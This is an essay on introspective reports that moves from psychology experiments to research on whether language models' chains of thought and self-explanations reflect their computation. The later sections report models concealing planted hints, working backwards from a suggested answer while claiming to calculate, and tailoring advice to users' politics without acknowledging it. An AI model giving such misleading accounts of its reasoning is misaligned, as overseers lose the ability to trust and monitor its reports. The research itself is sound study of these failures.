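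Neither laboratory could prove the other wrong, because an observer at Würzburg might have missed a faint image and one at Cornell might have produced an image by searching for it. In *The Schema of Introspection*, Titchener (1912) complained that psychologists used "introspection" so loosely that it might refer to a "wholly imaginary" procedure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *European Responses*, some German psychologists gave up experiments on the general workings of the mind and studied people's values and motives instead.

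Watson rejected introspection in his 1913 manifesto but still accepted one kind of report, thinking aloud. In 1920 he became the first person to publish an analysis of someone thinking aloud, as Ericsson (1987) points out in *Theoretical Implications from Protocol Analysis on Testing and Measurement*. Watson believed that thinking was silent speech, so he saw thinking aloud as the same behaviour made audible.

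### What there is to report

The best defence of introspective reports is a theory of where they come from. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) distinguished two kinds of memory. Short-term memory contains what a person is attending to, perhaps four familiar items at a time. Long-term memory contains far more, but searching it takes time and sometimes brings up the wrong thing. People can report what is in short-term memory now, and some of what was there earlier if they stored it and can find it again. They can only guess at anything that never entered short-term memory.

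An adult who adds 3 and 4 has nothing to report except the numbers and the answer, because the 7 simply comes to her. But if she multiplies 17 by 45, she should be able to report the 3 she carries and the 315 she gets from 7 times 45. With enough practice at any task, the steps stop passing through short-term memory, so a beginner may be able to report steps that an expert can't.

Ericsson and Simon noticed that the mental contents Nisbett and Wilson accepted people could know include nearly everything the theory puts in short-term memory. They also found a neglected detail in Maier's two-cord experiment. The people who didn't mention the moving cord were those who said the solution had come to them in a single step, while everyone who described more than one step mentioned it.

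Delay makes reports worse. A few seconds of counting backwards in sevens can erase the contents of short-term memory, and storing a new item in long-term memory takes about eight to ten seconds. An experimenter who asks "How did you do these?" only at the end of a session is asking about dozens of similar trials that have merged in the person's memory. It is easier for her to work out how someone would sensibly do them than to remember how she did.

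People may make the same kind of guess when asked a "why" question, even without a delay. When people have to name a word beginning with *a*, many say "apple", and report only that the word came to them. If an experimenter asks why they chose it, they may suggest that they learned it with the alphabet. That could well be true, but they didn't observe it. In another experiment, a boy could tell from patterns on a wheel of fortune whether he was about to win. When the experimenters asked how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones, he said he didn't know. When they pressed him, he gave a description that didn't fit the patterns.

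Thinking aloud avoids "why" questions. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, recommend telling people to concentrate on the task and say whatever comes to mind, without describing or explaining it to anyone. Most people need some practice, because they are used to talking to someone. People who are thinking aloud speak in fragments and rarely correct themselves. People who are explaining themselves have to speak in complete ideas, check that the listener can follow, and supply reasons they may not have had.

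Having to find reasons can change what people do. In a 1962 experiment, Robert Gagné and Ernest Smith had people solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another. Those who had to give a reason for every move solved it in fewer moves, and then did better on a harder version. Their reasons may have accurately described how they solved the puzzle, but these people would have solved it less carefully in silence.

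### Thirty-six times twenty-four

Ericsson gives a transcript of someone multiplying 36 by 24 while thinking aloud. The person says that 4 times 6 is 24, then "4" and "carry the 2". They then say that 4 times 3 is 12, then 14, then 144. For the second half, they say a zero, 2 times 6 is 12, carry the 1, 2 times 3 is 6, then 7, then 720. They add 144 and 720 to get 864.

If this is how the person did it, some wrong answers are much more likely than others:

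- Forgetting to carry the 2 turns 144 into 124, and the answer becomes 844.
- Forgetting to carry the 1 turns 720 into 620, and the answer becomes 764.
- Leaving out the zero turns 720 into 72, and the answer becomes 216.

Someone else might work out 36 × 24 by multiplying 36 by 25 to get 900 and then subtracting 36. She would also get 864, but her typical mistake would be to forget the subtraction and say 900. So if a person reports carrying digits, we have good reason to believe her if she keeps making mistakes like 844 and 764 on similar problems, but not if she keeps making mistakes like 900.

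The steps should also predict how long a problem takes. Multiplying 31 by 22 involves no carrying, so it should be quicker than a similar problem that does. Dansereau and Gregg (1966), in *An information processing analysis of mental multiplication*, counted the steps that each problem would need on paper, such as multiplying, adding, carrying and holding a number. The count closely matched the time it took to solve the problems mentally, and it seemed to make no difference whether the person worked silently or aloud.

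A still better test comes from a 1978 experiment by the psychologists Hamilton and Sanford, which Ericsson describes. People saw two letters, such as M and O, and had to decide whether they were in alphabetical order. They usually took less than two seconds, but they were slower when the letters were close together in the alphabet. From the times alone, it looked as if everyone used a single process that took longer for closer letters.

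Hamilton and Sanford also asked people what they had just been thinking. On some trials, people said they simply knew the answer. On others, they said they had run through part of the alphabet, such as "LMNO". When the researchers separated the two kinds of trial, the original pattern disappeared. The distance between the letters had no effect on response times when people said they just knew. When they said they had recited, their times rose in a straight line with the number of letters they reported, and each letter added about as much time as it takes to recite one.

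These reports revealed something about the process that the experimenters could not see in the response times. People more likely remembered the letters than noticed that they were slow and inferred that they must have been reciting. To produce the straight line by inference, they would have had to convert fractions of a second into the right number of letters.

Behaviourists once had evidence that seemed to count against introspective reports. William Verplanck and Stuart Oskamp had people sort picture cards into two piles and state the rule they were following. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people put 71.8% of the cards in the right pile but stated a suitable rule on only 48.4% of trials. Verplanck concluded that what people said no longer matched what they did.

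Donelson Dulany and Daniel O'Connell pointed out in 1963 that someone who doesn't know the rule will still put half the cards in the right pile. If *k* is the share of trials on which people knew the rule, then:

*k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 2 = 0.718

This makes *k* 43.6%, close to the share of trials on which people stated a suitable rule. When Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. It is very hard to believe that their words were unrelated to whatever guided their hands. But this doesn't prove that stating or thinking of the rule guided them, because one inner state could have produced both the words and the movement.

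### Does thinking aloud change the thinking?

Psychologists call a report *reactive* if giving it changes the process it is about. Ericsson and Simon predicted that thinking aloud would not be reactive when the thoughts were already in words, and would only slow people down when they had to put a mental picture into words. In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested this by combining 94 comparisons between people who spoke while doing a task and people who did it silently. The comparisons included nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had almost no average effect on how well people did (a correlation of −0.03), but describing or explaining their thoughts made them do better. Both kinds of speaking tended to make them slower.

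But an average close to zero can hide large effects in opposite directions. In *The validity of verbal protocols* (Russo, Johnson and Stephens, 1989), 24 students did four tasks, some silently and some aloud. Thinking aloud lowered their accuracy at adding three three-digit numbers in their heads by 14 percentage points, but raised their accuracy at picking the better of two gambles by 20 points. They took 44% longer to solve anagrams, with about the same accuracy. Ericsson and Simon had warned that speaking might disrupt tasks that rely heavily on memory, which would explain the result for addition. Their theory did not predict the improvement with gambles. Perhaps the students did the arithmetic for the gambles more carefully because someone was listening.

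Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee an unchanged process either, since two methods can lead to the same number of right answers. Russo and colleagues sensibly recommend that researchers always include a silent group and compare both speed and accuracy.

Asking for a report just after the task avoids interrupting it, but then people forget things or fill in gaps. Russo and colleagues also had students solve problems silently and describe their thoughts immediately afterwards. When students could see only their own answers, they made 25% fewer statements about the addition problems than when thinking aloud, and 74% fewer about a set of visual puzzles. When they could see the original addition problem, they made about a third more statements than when thinking aloud. Some of the extra statements may have been real thoughts that students had been too busy to mention. But with the numbers in front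 of them, students could easily have done the sum again and reported the second attempt.

A later study with simpler arithmetic had a better result. In *Verification of Multiplication Facts*, Bourne, Romero and Rickard (2006) asked people to judge whether a multiplication was correct and then describe their thoughts. Participants' speeds and errors followed much the same pattern as in an earlier experiment without reports.

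### Choosing a home a hundred times

People don't think aloud in numbers when choosing a home, so it is harder to check their reports of how much the kitchen mattered. Morris and colleagues used people's choices to estimate how much each feature mattered to them. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes. Each home had nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, which the researchers varied from one choice to the next.

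In the simplest model, a person gives each feature a *weight*, which says how much it counts, and adds up the results:

value of a home = (weight of size × size) + (weight of kitchen × kitchen) + …

Suppose one home scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and another scores 0.3 and 0.8. A person who gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20 values the homes at about 0.72 and 0.39, so she chooses the first. If her weights were swapped, she would value them at 0.33 and 0.66 and choose the second. Many sets of weights are compatible with one choice, but far fewer with a hundred, and a computer can find the set that fits best.

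The researchers also allowed for shortcuts. Some people look at only one feature, some treat every feature they care about as equally important, and some count which home is better on each feature without considering by how much. Only 40% of participants weighed everything fully, as earlier studies had assumed everyone did. Those studies could therefore have counted a truthful report of a shortcut as a mistake.

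After making their choices, participants rated how much they had cared about each feature. The average correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights estimated from her choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of choices between homes, and 0.57 in a study of choices between films. About half the people choosing homes had used only one feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations without them were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at identifying their whole method. Between 35% and 47% got it completely right, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

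These reports were much more accurate than most experts expected. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty made the lowest predictions, averaging 0.32.

The observers were less accurate than the people who had made the choices, but they still did fairly well, with average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. Much of what people reported could therefore have come from watching their own choices.

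The choosers' extra information might not have come from introspection. Someone may already know that she would hate a small home, and report that rather than anything she noticed while choosing. If so, people with more experience of choosing homes or films should have been more accurate, and so should observers who resembled the person they were judging. Neither was true, which makes this explanation less likely, though the researchers accept that they have not ruled it out.

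This is much better evidence than the study of the job applicant who spilled coffee. Each participant saw the features vary many times, so the researchers could estimate what affected each person's choices, not just the group average. The task also made accurate introspection easier, because the features were laid out in a table and the instructions told people to pay attention to how they were choosing. Someone who decided on the third trial to go by size only had to remember that decision. In a real home, she might be influenced by a smell in the hallway that she never thinks about.

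People's accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Those who described themselves as reflective or insightful were no more accurate than anyone else, so a person's confidence in her own insight is a poor reason to believe her reports.

Parents choosing schools seem to know less about their own weights. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a 2024 study, found an average correlation of only 0.39 between how important parents said a feature was and how much it affected their choices. This is not directly comparable with the figures for homes, because it measures whether parents who say they care more about class size, for example, are more influenced by it than other parents, rather than whether each parent ranks the features correctly. Parents' stated weights would have led them to a different school in 16% of the choices.

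A stronger test would be to change how much weight someone gives to different factors in a choice, without her knowing how, and check whether her report changes too. Morris and colleagues suggest using subtle visual cues that are known to affect choices, and researchers have since run a related experiment on language models.

### Scoring confidence

When people say how sure they are of an answer, researchers can check the report against whether the answer was right. Suppose a woman answers 100 quiz questions and marks each answer "sure" or "unsure":

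| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 54 | 6 |
| Unsure | 16 | 24 |

We can score her confidence by the probability that she was surer of a randomly chosen right answer than of a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Her score is about 0.79. A score of 0.5 would mean that her confidence contained no information about which answers were right, and 1 would mean that she was always surer of her right answers than of her wrong ones.

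This score measures whether she can tell her right answers from her wrong ones, not whether she is overconfident. If "sure" meant "99% certain", she would be overconfident, because only 90% of those answers were right, but her score would still be 0.79.

The score also tends to be higher when the task is easier, which makes it hard to compare people. In 2012 Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed a correction for tasks such as deciding which of two faint patterns is on a screen. They first estimate from a person's answers how well she can tell the patterns apart. They then calculate how well she would have to tell them apart to produce her confidence ratings, if she used all her information to rate her confidence. If the second figure is only 70% of the first, her ratings reflect less information than her answers do.

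Even a high score doesn't show that she is monitoring anything inside her. Suppose 60 of the questions were about European capitals and 40 about African rivers. She believes capitals are easy, so she marks "sure" for every capital and "unsure" for every river. She would get exactly the results in the table without considering how well she knew any answer, and a stranger with a list of the questions could have filled in the same ratings.

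Researchers can expose this by scoring the capitals separately. She marked them all "sure", so her score would fall to 0.5. They can also compare her ratings with predictions from other people's results. Thomas Nelson and colleagues made this comparison in 1986, using general-knowledge questions that students had failed to answer. The students predicted which answers they would recognise later. Their predictions were better than chance, but less accurate than predictions based on how difficult other people had found each question.

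People may also base their confidence on how long they took to answer, since slow answers are more often wrong. An observer with a stopwatch could do the same. A person's confidence shows privileged access only if it still predicts her mistakes after researchers account for the question, her speed and anything else an observer could use.

### A beep at a random moment

Thinking aloud is useful when someone is working on a problem, but most of life isn't spent that way. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt developed *descriptive experience sampling* to study ordinary experience. People carry a beeper that sounds at random a few times a day, and they note down what they were experiencing just before each beep. Within a day, an interviewer helps them describe it, trying not to suggest what they should find and accepting "nothing" as an answer.

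Hurlburt's method revived the dispute over imageless thought. Some of his participants reported thoughts without words or images, which he calls *unsymbolised thinking*. One woman was wondering whether a friend would collect her in his car or his truck, but she reported no words and no image of either vehicle. A 2008 study of 30 students by Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt found such thoughts in about a fifth of the sampled moments. *Imageless Thought* (2006), a post on a philosophy blog, describes how Hurlburt re-examined the original dispute, rejected the standard story and concluded that the observers had largely agreed in their descriptions. If so, the psychologists mainly disagreed about how to interpret those descriptions.

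Hurlburt distrusts people's generalisations about their own experience. Some participants are certain that they think in words, then find hardly any words in their sampled experiences. Their surprise is some evidence that they are not just repeating their theories. It doesn't show that their new descriptions are right, because an interview can also give someone a new theory.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts even careful reports of current experience. Many people believe they see a wide area clearly and in colour all at once. He suggests they test this by looking straight ahead and slowly bringing in a playing card they haven't seen from the side. They usually have to move it almost to the centre before they can tell which card it is. He also asks people to picture the front of their house and say whether all of it is clear or only the part they are thinking about, and whether every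 part has a colour. Many become unsure, although they are supposedly experiencing the image as they answer.

The playing card experiment shows that people overestimate how much they can *identify* at the edge of their vision. They may also be wrong about how that area looks to them, but the experiment can't measure that. The imagined house is a more serious problem for introspection. The person is uncertain even though nobody has asked a "why" question, and because there is no delay, poor memory can't explain the uncertainty.

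Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel disagreed about how far to trust introspective reports, so together they interviewed a woman about what she was experiencing each time a beeper sounded. When they published the interviews in 2007, they still disagreed about how far to trust her reports. They could question her more carefully than Titchener had questioned his observers but, like him, they had no separate record of experience to check the reports against.

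However, someone who cannot say how clear her image of her house is may still be right that she was thinking about her house. Similarly, the multiplication transcript is evidence that the person was thinking "carry the 2", but not of whether the 2 was a sound, a picture or neither. Titchener told his observers not to describe what they were thinking *about*, and so discouraged the kind of report that psychologists have been best able to check.

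### How to ask about the umbrella

If the neighbour wants evidence about why the woman takes her umbrella, he should ask her what is going through her mind as she picks it up, rather than why she is doing it. "Were you picturing rain?" is a poor question, because she could say yes to be agreeable. Ericsson and Simon similarly argue that an experimenter studying problem solving learns more when someone mentions a step unprompted than when they agree that they used it.

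If she says only that she was thinking about the bus, he shouldn't conclude that there was no image, because she may have had one too briefly to mention it. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that such a record is relatively reliable only for "what it positively contains".

His questions might also start to affect her. After a week, she may picture rain because she sees him coming. He should leave her alone on some mornings, chosen at random, and check from his window whether she takes the umbrella as often as on the mornings when he questions her.

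He then needs to compare her reports with what she does. The most useful reports would include a detail that should affect her behaviour. If she owns a large umbrella and a folding one, and takes the large one on the mornings when she says she pictured a downpour, her reports are more likely to describe something that helped her choose.

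## Do language models' explanations describe how they reached their answers?

The neighbour can only compare what the woman says with what she does. Researchers studying a language model can also record what happens inside it and change part of it to see what effect that has.

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. It computes each token by passing numbers through many layers of simple units. The numbers these units produce are the model's *activations*. Some layers process information at one position in the text, and others carry information from earlier positions to later ones. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of human writing and then train it further to be a useful assistant. Many models now also write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Models trained specifically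 to do this at length are called *reasoning models*.

Language models' training gives a new reason to doubt their self-descriptions. A model learns from millions of passages in which people explain their sums, choices and feelings, so it can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened inside the model. Further training can also teach it what to say about itself. It has learned many of the shared theories that, according to Nisbett and Wilson, people use to explain themselves. Skinner's child had a toothache when his parents taught him the word, whereas a model learns to explain its thinking mostly from text about how people think.

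### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

The clearest mismatch comes from a simple sum. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer Anthropic, for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9.

The researchers had a way to check. They built a more readable approximation of the model out of 30 million *features*, many of which become active for a recognisable concept, such as a number ending in 9. They then traced which features had led to the answer, and found two calculations running side by side:

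- One was approximate. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other dealt only with the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two calculations together give the right answer without carrying anything.

The model's explanation was partly right, because the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But the explanation left out the estimate and described carrying a 1, which the researchers found no trace of. Anyone who had learned addition at school could have given the same explanation without knowing anything about the model. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition separately, as training strengthened whatever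 internal calculations produced correct answers. If so, nothing in training required the explanation to depend on the calculation.

The researchers got satisfying insight from the tracing method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured only a small part of what the model was doing, so they could have missed a carrying step. But they did confirm that the last-digit features affect what the model writes. In one test, the model used some of the same features to complete the publication date of volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

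### Planting a hint

Tracing takes hours of work even for a short prompt, so most researchers use a quicker test that resembles Nisbett and Wilson's experiments. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check the chain of thought for any mention of it.

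In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues found that hints of this kind changed models' answers without appearing in the models' written reasoning. In 2025 a team at Anthropic led by Yanda Chen tested six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews these studies and extends the test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions with and without hints, which always pointed to a wrong answer. The five kinds of written hint changed 10,276 answers. Young had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning behind these answers had relied on the hint and acknowledged it. It had in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.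 Bigger models did not reliably have higher rates.

Young also scored the same answers with a keyword search, followed by a panel of three other models for the unclear cases. This raised the overall rate to 82.6%, and the two methods disagreed much more about some hints than others:

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
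|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favoured this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's hidden data listed this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone had obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), the keyword search counted any mention of the professor's belief, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on that belief. Young concludes that a single faithfulness rate is not an objective property of a model.

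The choice of judge may also help explain why Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen's team had reported. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a report on experiments designed by people and run by an automated system at Redwood Research, also found a higher rate for DeepSeek-R1 than Chen's team did. When the much older Claude 3 Opus judged the same transcripts, the rate fell to near Chen's.

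The judges' disagreement over one answer shows why the question is hard. DeepSeek-R1 worked through a problem in contract law, chose B, and added that the question's hidden data gave B too, "so that confirms". Claude 3 Opus judged that the answer depended on this hint, and the newer Claude Opus 4.8 judged that it didn't. DeepSeek-R1 had chosen a different answer without the hint, which suggests that the hint mattered. But models often change their answers when asked again. On later attempts without any hint, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered about 15% of the questions it had first got wrong. Neither judge could determine from the text what DeepSeek-R1 would have answered on that attempt without the hint.

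The Redwood experiments covered 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6. Anthropic had reported that some earlier models no longer followed hints often enough for the test to be useful, but all 30 models still followed some. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. Their full reasoning may have mentioned the hints more often, because OpenAI releases only a summary, which could have left them out.

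All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, typically by 34 percentage points. Removing questions that the models could sometimes answer without a hint shrank this gap to 19 points. A model that follows a right hint can also find good reasons for the answer, so it may have less need to mention the hint.

Models that act as assistants also get information from emails, notes and search results. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, would report tailoring an answer to the user's views. In one scenario, a model received evidence of the user's politics and had to advise on a county vote about resettling Afghan refugees. The researchers looked for a stated decision to fit the answer to those politics, because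 a mention of them would not show what the model had done with the information.

Every model stated such a decision less often when it had to work out the user's views from raw material, such as emails, than when it received a summary. For every model, the rate also fell, by between 8 and 77 percentage points, when the same words arrived through a software tool rather than in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. However, each issue had only two sides, so some answers that seemed to show unacknowledged influence may have matched the user's views by coincidence.

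### Missing causes and idle reasoning

Reasoning that leaves out a hint may still be how the model reached its answer. For example, a professor's opinion that the answer is A might make a model look harder for arguments for A, and those arguments might then lead it to choose A. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that reasoning which omits a hint is often more than a justification added afterwards. Models write each step because it helps them reach an answer, and mentioning the hint may not help. Similarly, the shoppers' explanations may describe how they chose their stockings, even if they leave out something that influenced the choice.

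A different failure is reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on. The two can be set out in the same way as the image and the umbrella:

Missing cause: hint → reasoning → answer

Idle reasoning: reasoning ← question → answer

A model's reasoning can help produce its answer without mentioning everything that shaped it. The reasoning can also be a byproduct, in which case it could mention every hint and still have no effect on the answer. Checking whether the reasoning mentions a hint can detect only omitted causes. To detect reasoning that has no effect, researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

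In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested how much Claude models' answers depended on their written reasoning by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes. The effect on the answers varied a great deal from task to task. Other researchers have looked for a model's answer in its activations while it is still writing. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes their finding that models sometimes settle on an answer early and go on producing reasoning, which they called "Reasoning Theater". But *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well.

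*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that researchers have treated incomplete explanations as unfaithful ones. A model carries out many calculations at once, so any verbal account of them leaves things out. The version published in 2026 adds evidence that hints can change an answer through the reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions them. It also reports that models mentioned hints far more often when they could write more, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

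This is a good argument that the reasoning is part of the process, but it doesn't explain why the model chose A. If the professor's opinion changed the answer, an explanation that lists only legal arguments is misleading, however useful those arguments were to the model.

A model's written reasoning can also affect its answer while misdescribing where the steps came from. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required it to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The model can't work out such a cosine directly. When the researchers told it that someone had already got 4 as the answer, it wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, and that 0.8 times 5 is 4. Its internal features showed that it had divided the suggested answer by 5 to get the cosine it claimed to have calculated. When the researchers suggested a different answer, it produced reasoning that led to that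 answer instead. When the problem involved the square root of 0.64, which the model could work out, it calculated the root and gave the right answer whatever they suggested.

A user who reads only the final answer learns even less. Using keyword counts, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning and 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. When a model's reasoning mentions the hint, lack of access can't explain why its answer doesn't. Similarly, a person's silence about a swapped photograph doesn't prove that they failed to notice the swap.

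### Could another model predict it just as well?

Nisbett and Wilson tested for privileged access by asking whether people explain themselves better than an observer can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave language models a version of this test. They asked models to predict their own responses to a prompt, such as whether they would continue a series with an even number or what the second character of their reply would be. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning. The researchers then gave them the prompt itself and checked their predictions against their responses.

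At first the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy on kinds of prompt not in the training rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

That alone could mean that GPT-4o had learned general facts about its habits, which another model could learn too. The researchers therefore trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was 17 percentage points more accurate at predicting its own behaviour than GPT-4o was at predicting Llama's, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions also moved towards the new behaviour, even though this training included no questions about the model itself.

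Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may do this by working out its reply internally and then picking out the part it needs. Similarly, someone who wonders whether she would accept a second slice of cake can imagine the offer and notice that she would say yes. She may still have no idea whether hunger or politeness would be the reason. The models failed when a prediction depended on a long reply, such as a story, and their training didn't make them better at related tasks.

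*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), by Siyuan Song and colleagues, raises a different objection. GPT-4o and Llama were trained differently, and GPT-4o may have predicted Llama badly just because it tends to respond differently. The fair comparison is with a nearly identical model. Song and colleagues made this comparison for grammar, where the probability a model gives to a sentence directly measures what it has learned. They asked models whether sentences were acceptable and compared the replies with these probabilities. If a model has access to its own knowledge, its replies should match its own probabilities better than they match the similar model's. Song and colleagues found no such advantage.

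The two results are compatible. Binder's models predicted themselves poorly until they were trained to do it, and Song's had no such training. A model may also have access to one kind of information about itself but not another. But Song's comparison makes Binder's 17 points less impressive, since some of that advantage may come from the differences between Llama and GPT-4o.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, describe a stricter requirement that Song and colleagues also proposed in 2025. A model's report about itself has to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computing or less. Without that limit, an outsider with enough computing power could simulate the whole model, and no report could be more reliable than that. Even with the limit, the requirement is hard to meet on Binder's task. An outsider who wants to know whether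 the model would reply with an even number can just give it the prompt, which takes about as much computing as asking it to predict its reply and is much more accurate.

### What would have changed the answer?

Predictions are easier to test than explanations, but a question about causes can be put as a prediction too. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found such questions by having an automated investigator look for odd behaviour and then edit the prompt to see what had produced it. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was explaining a piece of code and wrote that randomNum(10, 2) gives whole numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually gives whole numbers from 2 to 11. The model made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. It had been misled by the names of the code's two inputs, "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake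 appeared only once in 30 attempts.

The researchers could then ask a model whether a particular edit would have changed its response, and check its answer against the result they already had. Training on many such questions made models better at predicting the effects of edits they hadn't seen, including the removal of a planted hint. By contrast, models trained only on hints had improved in a much narrower range of cases. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words had mixed results.

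Karvonen and colleagues don't claim that these models introspect. A model could have learned what tends to mislead models in general, such as a badly chosen name, and applied this to itself as an outsider would. Its predictions would still help someone find out which parts of a prompt mattered.

### Macbeth buys a flat

Adam Morris, who led the study of people choosing homes, later worked on an experiment that gave language models new preferences to report. For *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 characters, each of whom always chose between two options of the same kind. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing which of two flats to buy. The options differed in five features, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each character a random weight between −100 and +100 for each feature, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings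 as high ones.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without including the weights. The models then made new choices on the characters' behalf, and the researchers used these choices to estimate the weights the models were using. The estimates closely matched the intended weights, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87.

In separate conversations, where the models couldn't see their earlier choices, the researchers asked them to imagine making such a choice and to state how heavily they were weighing each feature. The weights they reported correlated with the weights they used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Reports from the same models without the special training barely correlated with those weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about flats can't explain the result.

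The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved the models' reports about choices for which the researchers had not given them new preferences.

This is the best evidence that a language model can describe what influences its choices. Unlike Binder's task, this one required the models to report something about how they chose, which they couldn't do just by working out which flat they would pick. A correlation of 0.54 still leaves many errors, and it is lower than the 0.80 and 0.86 for people choosing homes. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers averaged over individuals in the human study and pooled all the characters here.

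Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspected. The models may have retrieved stored information about Macbeth rather than observed a choice in progress, much as a person may report a preference she has known about for years. The training could also have caused the choices and the reports separately. Fifty examples of Macbeth choosing small flats might make a model choose small flats for him and also make it more likely to write that he cares about smallness. The report would then be accurate, but it would not depend on the state that guides the choice.

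Further training can't easily separate these possibilities, because it might change the choices and the reports in the same way. Researchers would have to alter the model's internal state directly, without further training, and see whether its report changed.

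## Can a language model report its own internal states?

It is hard to change one mental state in a person without changing anything else. In a language model, researchers can add the activity pattern for a concept, such as rain, to the model's activations without changing the input text. They can then run the same text without the added pattern and compare the model's self-reports.

### Injecting a thought

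Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, called this method *concept injection* and tried it on nine Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Opus 4.1. (This is Jack Lindsey, who also worked on the study of how Claude adds 36 and 59.)

To find the pattern for bread, he asked a model to talk about bread and recorded the activations in one layer just before it replied. He did the same for many other words and subtracted their average. What remained was a list of numbers, or *vector*, that distinguished bread from other topics. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but suppose that a layer had only three:

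- Activations for "bread": (1.1, 0.9, 0.4)
- Average for other words: (1.0, 0.2, 0.5)
- Bread vector: (0.1, 0.7, −0.1)

Lindsey then gave the model a text that had nothing to do with bread, and changed the same layer as the model processed it:

new activations = old activations + strength × bread vector

At a strength of 2, this would add 0.2 to the first number and 1.4 to the second, and take 0.2 from the third.

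Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half the trials. He then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. When he injected nothing, the publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials. When he injected one of 50 words into Opus 4.1, at the layer and strength that worked best, the model detected the injection and named the word about 20% of the time.

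A reply counted only if the model said that it noticed something before it mentioned the word. In one reply, the model denied detecting anything, said that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", and then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. Lindsey excluded replies like this because the model could have inferred the thought from its own strange sentence.

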